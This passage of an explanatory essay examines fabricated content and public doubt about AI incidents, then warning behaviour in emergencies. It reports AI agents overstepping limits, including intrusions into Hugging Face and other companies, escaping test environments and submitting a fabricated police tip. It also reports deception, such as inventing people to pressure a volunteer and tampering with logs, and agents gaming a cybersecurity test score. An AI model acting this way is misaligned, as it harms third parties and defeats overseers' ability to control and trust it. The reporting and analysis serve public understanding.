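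404 Media reports that Ars Technica took the article down later the same day, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal two days later. On 15 February the editor-in-chief published a note admitting that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations and calling this a serious failure. The site later dismissed the reporter.

Ars Technica corrected the error quickly and honestly, but it removed the whole article, including the parts that were true. Shambaugh worried that readers would take the retraction to mean that the attack had never happened, and he wrote that some already had. He asked Ars Technica to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong.

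The attack was easy to confirm because the rejected code and the blog post were public. It was much harder to tell whether the agent had acted on its own. 404 Media wrote at the time that nobody could know, from what was online, whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person pretending to be one. Shambaugh then assembled records showing that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. No person works like that, so software was almost certainly running the account. But its owner could still have told it to write the post.

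The owner came forward anonymously in mid-February. He said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He also released the agent's instructions, which called it a "scientific programming god" and told it to have strong opinions and not to back down. Those instructions make his account plausible, and Shambaugh believes it. However, the owner had good reason to deny ordering the attack. He had also switched between several companies' models so that no company could see everything the agent did. Company logs might settle such a question in another case, but here each company's logs would show only part of what happened.

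The attack persuaded some people even though an AI agent wrote it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post and not to his reply or the original discussion. His estimate was an impression, not a systematic count, but it suggests that many people judged the dispute by whichever account they read first.

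### A false tip written by an AI model

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a witness statement without being asked to. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it remembered "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page.

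The page did not describe a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), so an attentive detective might have noticed that something was wrong. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. As ABC News reported in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), those instructions did not forbid submitting forms.

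A filter marked the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it and nobody believed it. This was fortunate, but it doesn't show that the police can recognize tips fabricated by AI, and they have not explained why the filter caught this one. The same three vague sentences from a real witness might also have gone to the spam folder, much as OpenAI's true warning to Services Australia sat unread in an inbox.

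Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, while the police called the delay unacceptable. Both assessments are reasonable. The impact was small because of a spam filter in Philadelphia, and nothing in Anthropic's test would have stopped a more convincing tip from reaching a detective.

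This case also shows a limit of looking for a hoaxer's motive, since the model had nothing obvious to gain and Anthropic had not wanted it to contact the police. Pennsylvania's law against false reports applies to "a person" who knows that he has no information, as Geo News noted, and it is unclear how it would cover a model carrying out a test. Public bodies may receive more submissions like this. The US State Department reported that an Anthropic agent had filed 20 incomplete visa applications, according to bdnews24.com's *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026). Officials could once assume that anyone who filled in a form had a reason to, because doing so took a person some effort.

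### What the cases have in common

Each of the four cases combined something invented with something true.

| Case | Invented | Genuine | What exposed the invention | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | Some of the most alarming posts | The exposed database and the malware | A trace of the screenshots and Wiz's inspection | About a week |
| Delivery app | The post, the badge and the paper | Earlier misconduct by delivery companies | A watermark, an expert reader and a request for a name | About four days |
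| Shambaugh | Quotations in a news article | The attack on him | The man who was misquoted | Two days at most |
| Police tip | The witness statement | The unsolved murder | Anthropic, which was running the test | 81 days until the police knew |

Correction was fastest when someone outside the company or publisher responsible could see at once what was false, as Shambaugh could because he knew what he had written. It was slowest when only the people running the test were likely to notice. But even a few days is a long time on social media, and nobody has shown that the corrections reached most of the people who saw the original claims.

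These fabrications differed in who gained from them, if anyone did. Two of the viral Moltbook screenshots promoted apps. Nobody has established the supposed whistleblower's motive. Mantzarlis assumed it was a prank but pointed out that Russian influence operations also send reporters false leads to waste their time. The invented quotations and the police tip benefited no one. Someone who trusts any report that has no obvious beneficiary would therefore have believed half of these fabrications.

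The stories spread partly because they fitted what people already suspected. Newton mentions DoorDash's theft of drivers' tips and Uber's secret system for evading law enforcement, and the forged paper referred to Uber's system. Someone who knew this history could reasonably have thought another scandal likely and needed little evidence to believe in one. But a company's bad record is much stronger evidence that it mistreats drivers than that it uses a particular scoring system. The Moltbook posts also fitted readers' expectations, since decades of science fiction had prepared people for a robot rebellion.

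Newton thinks he would once have found the 18-page paper highly credible because of the work it must have taken. The fabrications needed only text and still pictures.

It is harder to say how an exposed hoax affects belief in the next true report. Ternovski and colleagues found that a general warning about deepfakes made people doubt a genuine recording, but reading a warning differs from discovering that a story one believed was false. In one real example, the Shambaugh case, 404 Media cautioned that MJ Rathbun might be a person pretending to be an AI, and in the same article cited Moltbook as a site full of people doing that. The caution was sensible, although later evidence favoured a real agent.

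Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, largely endorses a theory that predicts a much broader loss of trust, in which people eventually respond to everything online with "bewildered disbelief". A hoax does not justify so strong a reaction in someone who keeps track of how many leaks are genuine. If an editor has checked 20 leaks and found one fabricated, a second fabrication lowers the share of genuine leaks only from 95% to about 90%. A reader who has heard of only three leaks, and learns that one was fake, may conclude that a third of all leaks are fake.

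The editor could also apply the lesson only to sources like the one that deceived her, such as anonymous accounts with no history. This would protect named sources but hurt genuine whistleblowers, who often have to stay anonymous. Newton's demand for a name and a LinkedIn profile drove the hoaxer away within minutes, but it might also have driven away a frightened engineer with a true story.

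## Why the AI incidents disclosed in 2026 were doubted

Between July and October 2026, several AI developers, a company that AI agents had attacked and a British government agency disclosed incidents in which agents broke into real computer systems or tried to. The incidents were real, but many commentators doubted the reports. Their objections help show how much disbelief in genuine warnings comes from synthetic media and how much from distrust of the source.

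### What each disclosure rested on

Hugging Face, the victim, published the first report, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. The company had brought in outside forensic specialists, and it had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realized that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder.

For those five days the public had only the victim's word. Better evidence came on 26 August, when OpenAI released a full technical report. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) summarizes it. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, published a separate account. They represented METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, and had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days without payment from the company.

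The researchers' review mostly covered 7 to 13 July. It left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI conducted its investigation. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces a statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the researchers' conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Everyone else had to rely largely on excerpts and the researchers' judgement.

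After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic examined its own tests (Fortune, 2026). On 30 July it announced that its models had hacked three outside companies earlier in the year. None of the companies had noticed, so the first report had to come from Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) expected the news to intensify the debate about the security risks of advanced models.

Meta's case became public through a leak. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited unnamed people who said that a model called Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. A Meta spokesperson confirmed a breach on 5 August. The spokesperson blamed the testing company Irregular for accidentally giving the model access to the internet, in a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026).

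Meta did not name the victim. According to AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1*, it had also not publicly confirmed which model was involved or what had happened inside the other company's systems. The public had to rely on a spokesperson's brief statement and an article based on anonymous sources. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) treated the incident as real in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, but she based the letter on Meta's disclosure and press reports, so it did not independently confirm the incident.

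Also on 5 August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed an incident in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting harmful code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

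AISI's disclosure was unusually easy to corroborate. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that it came with a 35-page technical report. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the actions had broken its rules, and neither developer disputed the findings in its reply to ABC News. The volunteer had dealt with the agent directly. However, AISI and GitHub removed the material that the agent had left online. This protected other users, but people who read about the incident later could not examine the material themselves.

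Parekh (2026), in *AI*, collected many of the further cases that followed in September. OpenAI disclosed dozens of incidents in which its agents had sent internal data to outside websites, including 53 images that users had given to ChatGPT. It said it could not notify those users, so they could hardly confirm its account. Other cases had support from outside the company. Australia's prime minister spoke publicly about the Medicare breach, and a report that used data from the research firm Transluce found that OpenAI's agents had accessed a United Nations trade website more than 16,000 times between April and June.

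Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour. Her sources were anonymous and many of the episodes were not public, so readers could not check the total. The total included failed attempts and some tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the episodes were not known to have caused harm.

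The total is plausible if the companies run enough tests, since it depends as much on the number of runs as on how often models misbehave. Anthropic had reported that its model Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where the task could not be solved any other way. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts, and Mills's sources said that AI companies conduct hundreds of thousands of runs or more. In October, Anthropic added another published case, the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

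### The case that the companies had a motive

Bordoloi (2026) argued in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta* that the announcements were a form of advertising. He wrote that dangerous AI attracts more attention than good AI, and that attention matters to investors, particularly in AI's "IPO season", when companies were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. He quoted Jake Moore of the security company ESET, who thought Meta was trying to "hitch its wagon to OpenAI's star", and another expert who called Meta's disclosure "a stunt".

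Others suspected a political motive. Hussain (2026), in *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?*, described a New York Post investigation that claimed OpenAI and Anthropic had oversold the incidents to push the US government towards rules that would keep out competitors. She argued that if the largest companies define what counts as safe, compliance costs rise fastest for smaller rivals, open-source projects and foreign firms. Bolt (2026), in *AI Experts Say That the 'Rogue AI' Scare Was Overblown*, also emphasized that large AI companies benefit from regulation.

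This argument has some force. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed his proposal to place outside evaluators inside companies. An incident that makes AI look dangerous helps the case for such measures, but it would do so whether it was real or invented, so the motive alone can't show which it was.

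Hussain also thought the disclosures looked like a carefully sequenced publicity campaign, since they came on 16, 21 and 30 July. A simpler explanation is that each disclosure prompted the next. OpenAI traced the attack that Hugging Face had reported, and OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. Several companies may disclose similar incidents within weeks because the others learn from the first disclosure what to look for.

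Hugging Face's role is even harder to reconcile with a campaign. It reported the attack without knowing whose model was behind it, and it had reasons not to help OpenAI obtain restrictive rules. Its business depends on people sharing AI models openly, and Hussain counts open-source projects among the likely losers. In a statement that OpenAI (2026) published with its admission, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that AI safety would be "solved in the open". The two companies agreed about the attack despite their different interests in regulation. Hugging Face did have one reason to exaggerate, because a company looks less careless if its attacker was unprecedented.

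The sceptics' theory fits Meta poorly. Meta had been publicly traded since 2012, so it had no stock-market debut to promote. Hussain lists Zuckerberg among the executives who wanted companies to keep moving quickly, so alarm did not obviously serve his position on regulation either. Meta also confirmed the incident only in response to a press report. It could have arranged the leak itself, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

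Bordoloi treated Meta's silence about the victim as another sign of a stunt. A company might be vague to attract publicity, but it might also want to protect the victim or avoid a lawsuit. The silence is therefore weak evidence either way, though it left outsiders unable to check the story.

An upcoming share sale also gives a company conflicting incentives. A powerful model may impress investors, but they may also worry about lawsuits and new restrictions, and a company that invents an incident risks punishment for misleading them. OpenAI paused training on its most capable models for two weeks in late July and did so again in September, according to Parekh. Such pauses delay new products, so they are some evidence that the company took the problem seriously, though a sceptic could reply that they are also good publicity.

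AISI's statement is the hardest to explain as marketing, because the agency does not sell models and its own tests had gone wrong. It admitted that it had deliberately given the agents internet access, had not monitored the tests in a way that could have stopped them sooner, and had been too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. An agency might gain importance by finding dangerous behaviour, but it would normally prefer to do so without endangering the public.

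### Whether the descriptions were exaggerated

Other critics accepted that the incidents had happened but objected to how companies and journalists described them. Hussain reports that Abhi Kumar, an AI entrepreneur, thought the Hugging Face attack looked more like a failure to secure a test than a machine "waking up". Pinsent Masons pointed out that AISI had disabled some safeguards and had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

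The word "escape" fits some of these incidents better than others. AISI said its models had not escaped from their test environment, because it had intentionally given them internet access. Meta's model had internet access because of a setup error. OpenAI's test environment gave the models no direct internet access, and they found and exploited a previously unknown flaw to get it. A reader who learns that "escape" was wrong in one case may also reject it in OpenAI's, where it was reasonable.

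The critics were also right that people had set the goals. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack, 93% were from this unsolved group. The agents went to extremes in pursuit of a test score, which is very different from deciding to take over the internet.

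The test's poor design does not fully explain the behaviour. AISI found that faulty instructions had led agents in some runs to believe the task could not be solved within its limits, but agents in other runs behaved the same way even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not say how common the behaviour would be elsewhere, or when the agents had understood that they were dealing with real people.

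Even careful accounts of the same attack can appear inconsistent. Mills described hundreds of agents attacking Hugging Face. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 that used an unauthorized message board between 7 and 13 July, while Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) referred to thousands. These figures may cover different groups or periods, but a reader who sees all three could easily suspect exaggeration.

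In one respect, OpenAI's first account made the incident sound less damaging to the company than it was. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. In August, it published a timeline showing that the alarm had come on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's public report. The timeline also showed that some employees had seen agents using an unauthorized message board in late May, but that the leaders of the response to a related security problem in early July had not understood this. A company can play down its mistakes in the same announcement that makes its technology sound impressive, so someone who reads it only as hype may underestimate the negligence.

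### Whether anyone called the records synthetic

No one seems to have published an allegation that AI fabricated Hugging Face's log, OpenAI's records or AISI's report. An anonymous user may have claimed this somewhere, but the claim played no visible part in the debate. Critics who raised share sales and regulation were questioning the motives of those disclosing the incidents, and critics who complained about "escapes" were objecting to exaggeration. Calling a disclosure a "stunt" also doesn't imply that anyone forged a document.

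This absence is striking because the records would have been easy to challenge. OpenAI published short excerpts from its agents' reasoning, including one in which an agent called its own actions "arguably unauthorized", but anyone could have typed those words. Hugging Face used AI to analyse the intruder's log, and AISI combined automated scanning of its transcripts with checks by experts. Yet critics did not dismiss the evidence on the grounds that AI had written some of it and helped to interpret much of the rest.

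The closest thing to a doubt about authenticity came from the investigators. Greenblatt reported that the agents had tried to tamper with logs during the attack. This is a good reason to compare logs from both ends of a connection, but it does not suggest that OpenAI invented its records.

Critics may not have raised the possibility of forgery because they had simpler objections. The companies published their statements on official websites, so it was clear who had written them. More importantly, the people who usually benefit from calling evidence fake are those it incriminates, and in most of these cases they had admitted to the incident themselves. OpenAI, for example, had announced that its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it could not sensibly claim that the evidence was a deepfake.

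The disclosures are therefore a poor test of the liar's dividend. A better test would be a genuine transcript that an employee leaked and the developer denied. Meta's case came closest, since the company could have denied the leaked story, but it confirmed the breach. Companies may also have successfully denied or never disclosed other incidents, which outsiders would not know to count.

### What the polls measured

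Published critics may not be typical of the public. The most relevant poll is Politico's September survey of more than 2,000 American adults. Only 26% thought that AI leaders' warnings about threats to humanity were a marketing stunt, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

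Landymore concludes that sceptics of the industry's warnings are a loud minority. The result suggests this, but some of the other 74% may have been unsure rather than convinced. The question was also about the future of humanity. Someone could dismiss such predictions as marketing and still accept that an agent broke into Hugging Face, or believe the predictions and doubt the break-in.

Other polls show that people strongly distrust AI companies but are still concerned about AI. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reported a poll of 1,277 American adults in which 73% said that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most had limited confidence in the companies' ability to regulate themselves. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported a survey in which about three in five people in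 Britain were not fans of the big AI companies.

Distrust of AI companies can make people more or less likely to believe that an incident happened. Someone who thinks the companies are dishonest has a reason to doubt their announcements, but someone who thinks they are careless has a reason to expect accidents. Many people probably think both, and they may accept a company's admission that it lost control of an agent while rejecting its assurance that nobody was harmed.

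Pollsters have mostly asked about trust, fear and policy. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) covers the leaders of major AI companies, and its *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026) covers the companies' ability to control their models and keep people from using them to hack confidential data. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. No pollster appears to have published results on whether people believed that a particular incident had happened, or whether those who did not believe it suspected a fake. The share of the public that doubted the disclosures is therefore unknown.

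### How distrust and convincing fakes could combine

In these cases, nearly all of the disbelief that critics expressed publicly involved distrust of the source or complaints about exaggeration, and almost none involved synthetic media. Synthetic media could play a larger role when the source is less certain, because distrust and convincing fakes make each other more damaging.

Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose a company publishes the log of an alleged incident, and a reader gave the incident a 50% chance beforehand. If the incident was real, the company would publish a log 80% of the time. If it wasn't, the company would publish a false log only if it wanted to fake one and could make it convincing. The probability of a false log is therefore the probability that the company would want to fake one multiplied by the probability that it would succeed. The table shows how likely the reader should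 think the incident is after seeing the log.

| Chance that the company would want to invent an incident | Belief if 10% of attempts at forgery succeed | Belief if all attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (a trusted company) | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| 50% (a distrusted company) | 94% | 62% |

Easy forgery lowers belief in the trusted company by about 1 percentage point and in the distrusted company by more than 30. These figures are invented, but the pattern follows from the multiplication. Convincing fakes therefore hurt a company with a reputation for hype more than a trusted one, even if neither has ever forged anything. Records from an independent victim help because, to fake an incident, the company would also have to deceive or recruit the victim.

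Fakes can also make a suspected motive more believable. Critics who accused AI companies of staging alarming behaviour to attract customers could point to the Moltbook screenshots that promoted messaging apps. That hoax showed that people do fake alarming AI behaviour to sell products, though it was not evidence against Hugging Face.

The incident at AISI may eventually make corroboration harder as well. The agent there created false identities without being told to, so inventing witnesses no longer takes a human deceiver. People who know this have good reason to give less weight to unfamiliar accounts that agree with one another, even when those accounts belong to real people who saw what happened.

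## How doubt changes what the public does in an emergency

Critics of the 2026 disclosures could take weeks to decide what they believed, and being wrong had few consequences for them. Someone who gets a missile or tsunami alert on their phone may have only minutes, yet most people spend some of that time checking. They ring a relative, turn on the television or look at what the neighbours are doing. Disaster researchers call this "social milling", according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. Milling helps people find the facts they need to choose well, but it uses time they could spend taking shelter.

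People look for practical details as well as proof that a warning is true. *Evolutionary Characteristics and Influencing Factors of Public Response Behaviors* examined online comments about Typhoon Ragasa in China. Before the storm arrived, people mostly asked when it would make landfall, how strong the winds would be and whether they would still have to go to work. An alert that answers such questions can shorten the search for information, even for people who never doubted the warning.

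### How people in Hawaii checked a missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way, that people should seek shelter immediately and that this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency agency had mistaken an exercise for a real attack, as Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019) explain in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*. The alert was authentic, because the state sent it through the official system, but its content was false.

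According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), Representative Tulsi Gabbard of Hawaii checked with the state's National Guard and tweeted at 8:19 that the alert was false. The agency said the same on social media a minute later, but it did not send a correction to people's phones until 8:45. A real missile would have struck within 12 to 15 minutes of the alert, so anyone who waited for the agency's first public statement before deciding what to do would have used up nearly all of that time.

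Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, collected media interviews with 207 people who had received the warning and counted the ways they tried to confirm it. Knowing which checks people relied on makes it possible to work out how each could go wrong today.

| How people checked | Number of people | What could mislead them now |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 26 | Generated footage and invented witnesses |
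| Websites | 16 | AI-written news sites |
| Listening for sirens | 16 | An operator's mistake, or an intruder in the siren system |
| Contacting someone they knew | 15 | A friend who has seen the same fake |
| Television | 11 | A broadcaster repeating the original error |
| Calling the authorities | 3 | Little, if anyone answers |

The check people use most is now the easiest to fill with fakes. Thousands of people trying the least popular check at once would make it fail, although it is probably the hardest to fake. In 2018, seeing the warning on television did not independently confirm the one on a person's phone, because the agency's system had sent the same mistaken alert to phones and broadcasters.

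Sirens gave people an independent but imperfect check. Four of the 207 took no action because they had heard no siren, and their reasoning turned out to be sound. But one of the tweets that Murthy and colleagues quote announced "Sirens going off in Hawaii", and reading such a report is much weaker evidence than listening for a siren oneself.

Gissing and Avci estimate that about 64 people did not try to confirm the warning, and they count 136 who took some protective action. By contrast, most respondents to the University of Georgia's survey did not seek shelter immediately and looked for more information first. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Gissing and Avci counted calling or texting others as a protective action, and only 43 people said they had tried to shelter in the building they were in. Journalists may also have preferred to interview people with dramatic stories,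 while the survey relied on volunteers, so neither group represents everyone in Hawaii.

Many people believed the alert because it fitted the news. Thirty-six of those interviewed mentioned the tension between the United States and North Korea, which had made an attack seem fairly likely to them even before the alert. Only two said they had thought it was a joke or a hoax.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore the next warning

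Fabricated alerts could also do harm later if people who believed one take less notice of the next. Meteorologists have long worried about this "cry wolf" effect because about three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, but research on the effect is divided.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. They allowed for other influences, such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning. But they had no record of what people did when the warnings arrived, so something else about those areas could account for part of the difference.

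For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of counties that had had a tornado or a tornado warning within the past month. The calls covered 17 events between 2008 and 2010. People were less likely to have acted in counties where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. The coefficients imply that where this share was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing were about 39% lower.

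Puzzlingly, people did not seem to know how often their local warnings were wrong. About 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. The actual ratio did not predict people's estimates after controlling for other factors, and their estimates did not predict what they did. People may learn from experience without being able to put a number on it, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some way that the survey did not measure. Trainor and colleagues urge caution. Only 11% of the sample responded, and those who did were disproportionately women and people over 65.

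A larger survey found no such effect. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto questioned 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016 and matched their answers to county records. The actual share of warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether people had taken protective action. Those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. But the share averaged about 87% in these counties, and for roughly 30% of participants every local warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm. The survey therefore can't show how people would respond if a reliable system began to fail.

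An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) gives the details. The 354 students paid $1,000 in play money to salt the roads and lost $5,000 if they did not salt and the roads froze. Some received advice from a computer. They trusted and followed the advice less when 38 of the computer's 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were.

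Salting was worth the money whenever the chance of ice was above 20%. The advice to salt was right 36% of the time in one group and 32% in the other, so following it was better than never salting in both groups. The students who received more false alarms therefore lost money by becoming too sceptical. The effect was moderate, and slightly reducing the usual number of false alarms brought no significant improvement. Telling students the probability of freezing helped more, perhaps because a forecast of a 40% chance of ice did not seem wrong when no ice formed.

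These results suggest that a handful of false alarms is unlikely to make a whole population ignore warnings, though even a small drop in response could lead to more deaths. But they all concern honest errors by a forecaster or an adviser, and a forged alert may affect people differently. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and a few of them mentioned lies. People who forgive a reasonable warning that proves wrong may be less forgiving of a fake, or they may not blame the weather service at all once they learn that a stranger forged it. Nobody has tested which reaction is more common.

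The loss of trust may be limited to one kind of hazard. After the false missile alert, people in the University of Georgia's survey said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a missile warning. In tweets that Murthy and colleagues collected after the correction, mistrust of the authorities emerged as a new theme, and many people complained about how long the correction had taken.

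### What synthetic media has added

In July 2025, a very powerful earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula led to a Pacific tsunami alert. During the alert, AI-generated videos of waves and a false all-clear from the chatbot Grok could each have put people in danger. Grok's error was more obviously dangerous, since anyone who believed it might have gone back to the shore.

The videos could also have misled people less directly. A tsunami often arrives as a fast-rising flood instead of a tall breaking wave, and the first wave may not be the largest. Someone expecting the scene in the videos could have looked at a nearly normal harbour and concluded that the danger had passed. This is plausible, but no one seems to have checked whether anybody reasoned that way, or whether either error changed how many people left the coast.

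Beaty recommends showing people common fakes before each disaster season, including invented official warnings and exaggerated footage of damage, so that they learn the telltale signs. But those signs change as generators improve, and experiments by Ternovski and colleagues suggest that a general warning about fakes can make people doubt genuine recordings too. It may be safer to teach people where official alerts appear and how to confirm one. Beaty also wants social networks to have a crisis mode that promotes official information. European law already allows regulators to require this of the largest platforms. A crisis mode would help with genuine alerts whether or not users can recognize a fake.

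Forgers have since moved from faking footage of disasters to faking the warnings themselves. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) described a wave of viral videos, each announcing an alarming storm for a single US state. A resident who has seen several of these storms fail to arrive has experienced false alarms that no forecaster issued and that will not appear in any official false-alarm ratio.

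Official documents are just as easy to imitate. Bureau of AI's *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media* (2026) describes a forged notice of a statewide ban on bonfires, trail rides and other large outdoor gatherings, with state seals, a fabricated signature and a QR code. Mississippi's public safety department had to tell residents that the notice had no legal force and not to scan the code.

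Some synthetic warnings come from officials who mean well. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) describes a county emergency manager in Alabama who asked a chatbot for a graphic after Hurricane Isaias made landfall in October 2026, because he wanted local people to take the risk seriously. The graphic showed where a jet of high winds might threaten the coast. It was inaccurate, but anyone who checked its source would have found a real official. Most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, although experts told Bittle that the practice is probably already widespread.

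In wars, fakes circulate alongside genuine alerts for weeks at a time. During the 2026 war with Iran, fabricated videos, generated battle scenes and satellite images that appeared to be synthetic seem to have drawn hundreds of millions of views, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare*. In March, some apparently AI-generated videos supported a rumour that Benjamin Netanyahu had died in a strike. A local radio station, 106.9 The X, noted that commenters disagreed about what was real. This helps explain why people were then so suspicious of genuine videos of him.

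View counts are a poor measure of the danger from fake videos. Most people who watch a fake missile strike are far from any real one, and a view doesn't show whether the viewer believed it. To measure the danger, we would need to know how many people under threat saw a fake, believed it and moved somewhere less safe, and nobody has published that number.

### The Alan Turing Institute's review of 15 crises

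The most systematic attempt to collect such cases was *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, by Sam Stockwell, Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald. The security research centre of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published it in February 2026. The three researchers reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts and ran a simulated security incident (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). They identified at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI-enabled falsehoods played a part.

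*Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) divides the problem into three stages, the first of which is generation. After the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia in December 2025, a pro-Kremlin network shared a deepfake in which a survivor appeared to be faking his injuries. It drew more than 10 million views. Anyone who believed it would have dismissed a real attack. Other people created misleading pictures unintentionally. When the FBI released blurry images of the suspect in the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk, amateur investigators sharpened them with AI tools, which changed the shape of the man's face and details of his shirt.

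The next stage is the spread of false information, which some sites and accounts appear to publish for profit. In July 2024 a website called Channel3Now published a false name for the suspect in the murder of three girls in Southport, England. Its owners had set it up through a service that advertises AI-written content as a source of passive income, apparently with little human editing. Regent (2026), in *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit*, puts the number of AI sites that look like news at more than 2,000. After a man drove a car into a crowd at Liverpool football club's victory parade in 2025, inauthentic accounts produced 40% of the speculation that he was an immigrant or asylum seeker, apparently to earn advertising revenue.

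When people ask chatbots about events too recent to be in the training data, the chatbots search the web and may repeat the rumours that users were trying to check. Newswav's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* reports that Grok labelled the Bondi deepfake as real and wrongly labelled a genuine police video of a London protest as fake. The claim about the police video drew two million views.

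The report's count shows that AI-made falsehoods now accompany many crises, but not how much they changed any of them. Riots followed the Southport murders, and people shared AI-generated songs that urged listeners to "hunt down" groups they associated with the killer. A parliamentary inquiry, however, blamed the lack of official facts about the suspect, which left room for rumours. People could have spread those rumours without AI. Stockwell said in an interview quoted in Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* that only about 4% to 5% of disinformation in the 2024 European elections came from AI tools. The share during a sudden emergency may be quite different.

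The report's main recommendation is a government plan for AI-driven falsehoods in a crisis. The plan would include indicators to monitor, thresholds for official intervention, and agreed ways to exchange data with AI companies. The report also recommends that the companies share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, would look at the money people make from AI-written falsehoods, and the government would send advice on fact-checking to schools, universities and the public.

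Chatbots would also show a prominent warning when someone asks about an unfolding incident. This seems better than a general warning about deepfakes, because it tells people to distrust the chatbot when it is least reliable. It would not make them doubt an alert from the weather service.

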